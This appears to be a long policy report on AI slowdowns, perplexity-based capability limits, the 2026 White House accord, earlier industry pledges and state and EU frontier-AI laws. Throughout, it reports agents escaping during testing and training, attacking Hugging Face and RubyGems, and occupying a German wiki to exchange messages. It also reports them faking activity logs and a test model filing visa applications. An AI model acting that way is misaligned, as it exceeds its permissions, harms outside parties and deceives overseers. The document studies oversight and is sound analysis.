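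The Trump administration objects to any slowdown. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause". His reason was that China would not pause.

### Who could check

Outsiders may notice when an AI agent escapes, but it is much harder for them to tell that a company has stopped training. Transluce, an independent research firm, reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. But rivals could not match OpenAI's July pause while it was happening, because OpenAI had not announced it. OpenAI also waited three weeks, until 23 October, to announce that it had resumed training.

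Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the most promising answer to this problem. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in September the company promised outsiders such as METR employee-like access, with a desk, a badge and a laptop. Amodei wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

The evaluators' value to everyone else depends on whom they may tell. Amodei's September plan has them reporting incidents, but evaluators who have access to information may not be free to publish it, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's autumn assessment showed. An evaluator could confirm a training delay without revealing secrets, because knowing that a run has not started gives a competitor little help. OpenAI could then make its own delay depend on that confirmation.

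The table compares the autumn steps with the summer pauses.

| Step | Possible outside check | Cost to the company | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July pause | METR agreed to review the incident, which is not the same as checking the pause | Two weeks of some frontier training | Anthropic also paused, after incidents of its own |
| Anthropic's summer pause | METR agreed to review the incidents | Several weeks of some training | OpenAI had paused too |
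| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI's account named no outside verifier | 11 days and an abandoned training run | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 that month |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | Evaluators, if they can see training schedules | At least six weeks, partly recoverable | OpenAI proposed shared limits the same day |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Evaluators, if they can see how staff use new models | Two weeks without the newest model's help in capabilities research | No known equivalent |
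| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | The evaluators themselves | Outsiders may find and report faults | OpenAI used METR and Redwood for incident reviews |

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on safety standards, called the summer pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". Mandatory audits would help, but Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals to require audits in several states.

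### OpenAI's proposed limit on capability

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on "superintelligence", AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. In a passage quoted by Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

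Such limits need a measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. It measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

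Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Assuming natural logarithms, the two models in the example have losses of about 1.39 and 0.69. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

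Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He suggests that developers commit to a limit based on "perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would not cross it until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

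An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to predict which dangerous ability will appear next. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, also thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes this comment and supports publishing the scores, but doubts that they are enough on their own.

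One difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same 100 words, and each has a total loss of 100 over the passage. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are

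100/130 ≈ 0.77 and 100/150 ≈ 0.67

A limit of 0.70 would stop only the company whose model splits the text into more tokens, although the two models are equally good. Measuring loss per word would remove this difference, since both models would score 1.0. The companies would still have to test on the same text, and each now uses its own code. If they published a shared text, models could learn it during training, so an outside body would probably have to write the test and keep it secret.

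A more serious objection is that perplexity measures only the gains from pre-training. Companies improve their models afterwards through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In a reply on 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan noted that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The loss of OpenAI's models also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would not have covered most of that progress.

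Kaplan warned that if developers capped only pre-training, they would do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The summer's accidents support this concern, because both companies said their reinforcement learning environments were a source of the problem. Pachocki's "other measurements" could cover gains from reinforcement learning, but the companies would have to agree on which measurements to use.

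OpenAI's proposal also leaves out much that a binding limit would need. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) observes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes reads the proposal as a "fancy" way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI did publish its scores, which help competitors judge its progress. Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss curve, so it followed OpenAI at least on openness.

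### Limiting the level or the speed

OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable a model may become, while Anthropic's waiting period limits how quickly one model can help build the next. Suppose Fennick, the invented developer, is six generations away from a loss of 0.70. With a 14-day wait after each generation, it would reach that loss up to 84 days later and could then continue. With a limit at 0.70 and no waiting period, it would reach 0.70 on schedule, then stop until it met the monitoring milestone, which might take a month or ten years.

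The limit on capability level is therefore much stricter, provided that it is set below the point of danger and measures the right thing. A waiting period works even if nobody knows where the danger begins, but it never requires a company to stop. It also requires someone to decide which models "advance the frontier", and Anthropic decides that for itself. A developer could use both kinds of limit, and Amodei also wants governments to block models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. So far, only the 14-day wait is in effect, and Anthropic can end that experiment at any time.

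## Pledges signed with governments, from 2023 to the 2026 White House accord

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own slowdowns and could end them at any time. Leading developers have also made joint promises with governments as witnesses. They made the three main ones at the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again on 29 September 2026.

### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

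Seven companies signed the first pledge in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues list the eight undertakings. The companies would:

- have staff and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
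- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail;
- research the risks to society;
- use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

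The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released. If Fennick, the invented developer, had trained a model far better than its previous one but slightly worse than its rival Ostrow's, the text would not have covered it. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The Seoul pledge, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was more international. The British and South Korean governments announced it with sixteen companies, including France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to set its own thresholds for when severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it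 could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The Seoul promise was much stronger than anything in the 2023 text, but each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. The signatories gave no one the job of objecting if a company's policy conflicted with the promise. The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 is hard to reconcile with it, because it does not commit Anthropic to delaying a dangerous model if a rival with weak safeguards is close behind.

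### The accord's four layers

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. All six companies had signed the Seoul pledge. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not sign this one. The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of its text.

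Each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits". It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any faults. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess the controls. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from everyone involved and ensure the company deals with the problems.

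For example, Fennick might run a program that raises an alarm when a model in training tries to reach the internet. The internal team could stage an escape attempt to see whether the alarm sounds. The auditor would check whether the attempt was realistic and perhaps try others. If any attempt didn't set off the alarm, both the team and the auditor would tell the directors, who would have to make sure Fennick fixed it.

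The accord is more demanding than the 2023 pledge in that it also covers training. In 2023 the companies mainly promised to test models before release. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing in July 2026 and again during a training run in September, so a check just before launch would have come too late.

But under the accord, auditors assess only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If Fennick's alarm covered only one of its three data centres, an auditor could truthfully report that it was working as intended. The accord would be much stronger if auditors also had to judge whether the controls were adequate.

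The accord also covers less than the earlier pledges did. None of its four layers includes the public reporting or the protection of model weights that companies promised in 2023, or the promise made in Seoul to stop. Directors receive the auditor's findings, but the company does not have to share them with the public or the government.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
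|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, in three rounds | 16 companies at first, later 20, from several countries | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
| Main undertakings | Eight, from testing for dangerous abilities to marking AI-generated images | Set risk thresholds, publish a framework, and stop if safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds | Internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
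| Deadlines | None for particular undertakings | Framework due by February 2025 | None in the text; the companies agreed the first dates in December |
| Checks | No monitoring | No monitoring, though anyone can read the frameworks | An auditor that the company hires, reporting to its board |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### What "morally binding" means

Trump used the phrase "morally binding" in remarks to reporters, and also said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. No agency can fine a company for failing to hire an auditor, and members of the public who are harmed cannot sue to enforce the text.

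Trump also called the accord "almost like a constitution", in remarks quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). The comparison fails mainly because courts can enforce a constitution against an unwilling government but can't enforce the accord. The accord is closer to an oath, since six named people have publicly accepted a duty that anyone can now quote back to them.

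A scornful Newsweek commentary argued that morality is perhaps the last thing people associate with corporate boardrooms, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the magazine's coverage. That is too sweeping, since some executives plainly care about the danger. But an executive who cares may also sincerely believe that the company has to launch now to stay ahead of someone worse. A moral duty offers little protection in that case, because the executive decides when it applies.

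A signature may have some indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. The FTC's chairman is also one of the leaders of the White House's AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). If Fennick advertised that its controls had passed an outside audit when they had failed, the FTC might have a case over the false advertisement, but not over the failed audit itself. Fennick could avoid such a case by saying nothing about the audit, or by openly abandoning the accord.

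The government could also punish a signatory informally, for instance by taking its business elsewhere. Anthropic's exclusion shows how much that can cost a company. It also shows why such pressure is a poor substitute for a rule, because companies cannot predict what will provoke it and the government may use it in disputes unrelated to safety.

None of the three pledges lets anyone outside a company stop a release. The accord's board committee probably comes closest to an outside check, but its members, who are supposed to be independent, are still directors of the company. If Fennick's auditor found a broken alarm the day before a launch, it could tell the committee. If the committee let the launch go ahead, the auditor could resign, though a confidentiality agreement might prevent it from explaining why.

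A separate federal review does not fill the gap either. A June 2026 executive order lets developers give national security agencies early access to the models most capable at hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

### How well companies kept the 2023 pledge

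The fullest evidence on compliance is the study by Wang and colleagues, which used companies' disclosures up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on all thirty indicators, 480 decisions each, and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the pledge's vague wording. For instance, it is hard to say what counts as "advancing privacy".

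OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, then Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, Amazon and Meta at 67% each, and Nvidia at 50%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had had more than fifteen months to comply, so the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the pledge better, which would mean that part of a high score reflects what a company would have done anyway.

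The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because eight of the sixteen made no audio or image models and received full marks automatically. Excluding those marks would lower the average for the whole pledge by about three percentage points. The companies that did make such models still averaged 84%, which is a good result. Every company also reported its models' capabilities, which helps it advertise them.

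Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect threats from insiders. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, which is surprisingly low because the promise works only if people know about the reward. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company got credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

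These scores could be too low, because only one of the eight undertakings was a promise to report publicly. A company could have kept the other seven without publishing any evidence. The clearest example is security, where describing defences in detail may help thieves. Meta's zero is therefore weak evidence that it left its weights unprotected. The researchers reply that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

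The scores could also be too high. The researchers accepted companies' descriptions of themselves and gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All sixteen companies got a point for having an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government-backed consortium, but it was unclear whether members shared any information about risks there.

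This method favors companies with good lawyers and large communications teams. The rankings are still useful for comparing what companies were willing to show, but much less useful for judging which company was safest.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because signatories promised to publish a framework by February 2025. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories missed the deadline. Williams and Freund's more recent count is also twelve, which suggests that few of the others have published one since.

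One of the twelve, from xAI, was only a draft. The company published it on the first day of the Paris summit and wrote that it applied to future models not yet in development. xAI promised a revised version within three months and published it after about six.

The Seoul record of roughly 60% is not obviously worse than the 53% average for the 2023 pledge, and it is more informative because outsiders could see who was late without having to interpret the promise. They could also read the frameworks and criticise them. This is a good argument for including dates and documents in a pledge, even one with no penalties. But counting documents does not test the most important promise, which was to stop. METR could count a framework on the day it appeared, while usually only the company would know that a model had crossed one of its thresholds.

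### What has happened under the accord

The government has followed up on the accord more actively than the accord's wording suggests. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An incident at Anthropic prompted its first "action". A model the company was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

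The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning is worded more firmly than anything in the accord, but it does not create a legal duty.

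On 3 December the task force met all six companies and agreed the first dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that January date to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

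The companies will hire auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to check, which is a little odd. There may be a good reason, since an experienced auditor could help write sensible standards. But that auditor would later have to judge how well the standards work, and may be slow to find fault with them.

The dates are also voluntary, and Stan points out that none of them is a deadline for finishing the audits. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, announce it, and receive the first findings in 2028 without missing a deadline. As of early December, no signatory is known to have named its auditor or completed an audit under the accord.

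The accord also leaves unclear who qualifies as an auditor or evaluator. Desai (2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article that finds a "giant loophole" in the deal. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from a rule that required accreditation, but the question is still a good one. In the United States, an accountant who audits a listed company needs a licence and answers to a federal oversight board. The accord requires only that the auditor or evaluator be "independent", and the company hires them. Anthropic might argue that its embedded evaluators already meet the requirement. A large consulting firm with no experience of frontier models might also qualify.

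These gaps would be fairly easy to close. The accord commits the companies to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to decide who may audit them, what an auditor must be allowed to see, and when a summary must be published. The task force could ask for all of this at its next meeting. Both sides have shown they can add detail after signing, since the September text contained no dates.

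### Whether the accord headed off a law or prepared one

The timing supports the view that the accord headed off a law. On 12 September, Amodei called on governments to require outside evaluators and help companies slow down together, and his main rivals endorsed slowing in some form the same day. Seventeen days later, they all signed the accord, under which "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no limit on speed and gives the government no new power.

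The administration was fairly open about this purpose. At the signing, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Some supporters like the accord for the same reason. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a positive step in many ways and sees it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions open. The experiments by Malhotra and his co-authors also suggest that a joint pledge can weaken demand for a law.

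In the accord, the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, Mascellino reports, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the White House as weighing whether to do so. The four layers would also be easy to write into a statute, since US law already requires listed companies to have internal controls over their accounts, outside auditors and an independent audit committee. Congress tightened those rules after Enron collapsed.

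Few people are able to audit AI systems, so a law requiring audits would be hard to carry out immediately. If six companies pay for audits in 2027, there will be more trained auditors and a clearer idea of what an audit costs and which questions auditors should ask. Companies that already pay for audits also have less reason to oppose a law requiring them, and some reason to support one that makes their rivals pay too. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the White House's voluntary commitments among the "building blocks" of a federal safety system.

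So far the evidence for substitution is stronger. By early December the administration had turned none of the four layers into a binding rule, and its officials had presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. The companies can keep the auditors' findings to themselves, so legislators may learn little from the experience that is supposed to prepare them. Publishing the findings would change this more than any other amendment. If the public could read that two of the six companies had failed their audits, Congress would have a reason to act and a model to copy.

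President Biden followed the 2023 pledge with an executive order that imposed some binding duties, which seemed to be the first step toward turning the promises into law. His successor rescinded the order, while the companies' promises remained on paper. A pledge that leads only to an executive order may therefore produce rules that last no longer than one administration.

The accord has not ended demand for binding rules, even within the industry. In December, Microsoft, which had not signed the accord, used *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) to call for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It wanted this testing in addition to companies' own tests and independent assessments, which are roughly what the accord covers.

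## State and European laws that build on company promises

California, New York and the European Union each now have a law under which companies can be fined for not following practices that frontier developers started voluntarily, such as publishing a safety framework and describing a new model's risks. The California and New York laws mostly require a company to follow a policy it wrote itself. The EU law also imposes duties that do not depend on what the company promised.

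### What each law requires

California was the first state to pass such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million, which *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (McGuireWoods, 2025) calls "large frontier developers".

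These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Among other things, the framework must cover how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and protects model weights. But the act sets no safety standard of its own, according to a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis.

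In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as trusting companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own practices while the state checks their claims. They think it suits a technology that changes too fast for legislators to know what to require. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

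New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the act with SB 53 and let the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

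The EU's AI Act covers more companies than California's SB 53. Every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. If Fennick, the invented developer, trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would be subject to the EU's strictest duties but not to SB 53.

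| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must publish | Framework, any material change to it, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summary of training content |
| What they must do | Follow their own framework | Follow their own framework | Evaluate and reduce systemic risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
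| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

The New York figure comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the EU figures come from Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

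### Who signed the EU's code

The AI Act describes the duties on systemic risk in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. If it refuses to sign, it has to show this in some other way and can expect more questions from the regulator.

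The code's safety chapter closely resembles the companies' own frameworks. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, then develop or release a model only if they judge that its risks are within that limit. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, whereas a company that stays out of the White House accord has no equivalent duties.

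### The duties that companies resisted

California nearly had a much stronger law. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote before SB 53, would have made developers assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure. It would also have required yearly outside audits of the leading companies' safety practices and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, according to Mission Local. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

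OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic won amendments to it, then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Eight of California's members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and could give the public a false sense of security.

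Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, was milder from the start, and legislators weakened it further. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version required annual audits of whether companies followed their own protocols. The final law omits this requirement. The California Legislature's list of late changes shows that legislators also greatly reduced the maximum fine from $10 million, exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several trade groups opposed it or asked for changes.

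New York's bill also lost its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both states kept the duty to publish a framework, which most of the large developers were already doing. The duties they dropped would have let outsiders judge a company's safeguards or could have stopped a launch.

While running for Congress, Wiener said SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face. The claim is still plausible, because the bill covered some incidents in which a model acted on its own without causing injury. But OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack increased the risk of a catastrophe.

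### Whether these laws can require a pause

Neither state law allows officials to order a company to stop training or hold back a model. A company can be fined for breaking a promise to pause in its own framework, but it can delete the promise first.

The EU's powers go further. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Withdrawing a model from the European market would be very expensive for its developer, but it would not stop the developer from training the next model in California or selling the current one elsewhere.

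Signatories to the code have also promised to stop developing a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. This is the closest any of the three regimes comes to a duty to pause training, but it depends on the company's own judgment, at least until the AI Office challenges that judgment.

### California's first year

SB 53 did not help California learn about the Hugging Face attack, the year's best-known AI accident. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

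*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why some AI security incidents need not be reported. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, in four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

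OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so the exception for tests may not have applied. METR's later finding that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs makes deception easier to show. But nobody was hurt and the losses were limited, so it would be hard to prove that the risk of mass casualties had increased. Officials would often need a detailed report of an incident to decide whether the law required the company to report it.

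Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. There are no known fines under SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal would require developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, but it might not have covered the OpenAI agents that took over an abandoned German wiki to exchange messages, because they stole nothing.

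KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that on 4 September the state legislators Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and a colleague from Illinois asked the leading companies for another promise, an industry-wide safety pact.

### The EU's first inquiries

The AI Office was hiring 38 more people as its new powers took effect, according to Fortune (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

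OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), as summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents they had had and how they had changed their safety practices. By early December the Commission had announced no fine and had not ordered any model off the market.

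It is unclear whether the Act requires the companies to report the 2026 incidents. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law (DLA Piper, 2025). The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

The OpenAI incidents raise different questions under these rules:

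- **Hugging Face.** OpenAI notified the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Other lawyers think the exemption covers testing. OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was never released, although the agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not the unreleased one.
- **The German wiki.** OpenAI's agents occupied the site for two months in the spring and wrote roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the company had to report "without undue delay", if it had to report at all.
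- **RubyGems.** The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on this security incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be.

An exemption for testing makes sense while the test stays inside the laboratory, but it is much harder to defend once the model is on another company's servers, because a test can harm that company as much as any other intrusion. A company also cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and it was outside researchers who found the agents on the wiki.

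### How older laws can enforce a promise

A company's promise can also become enforceable under laws that were not written for AI. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. The first result is usually an order, and large fines follow if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, then paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

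In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The subpoenas do not show that either company broke the law.

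States have similar consumer laws. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". These suits concern claims about an existing product, which are easier to test in court than a promise about a future model.

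Under securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the company's registration documents without proving that the company intended to mislead them. The ban on fraud also covers private share sales. But courts are reluctant to treat general statements of principle as facts. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated its published ethics code, because the code expressed aspirations. Courts would probably treat "We take safety seriously" the same way, but "We have not released any model that failed this test" is a factual claim that investors could sue over if it was false.

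### What happens if Fennick releases early

Suppose that in March 2027 Fennick, which now has annual revenue of $2 billion, promises in its public safety framework to hold back its next model until a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons passes an outside test. Fennick repeats the promise on its sales page and in documents for a share sale. In May the classifier is still failing the test and a rival is about to launch, so Fennick releases the model anyway. Launching early earns it an extra $40 million.

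| Route | What somebody would have to show | Possible result | Fennick's best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Fennick broke its published framework | Up to $1 million per violation | It amended the framework before the launch |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | Up to $1 million per violation | Much the same |
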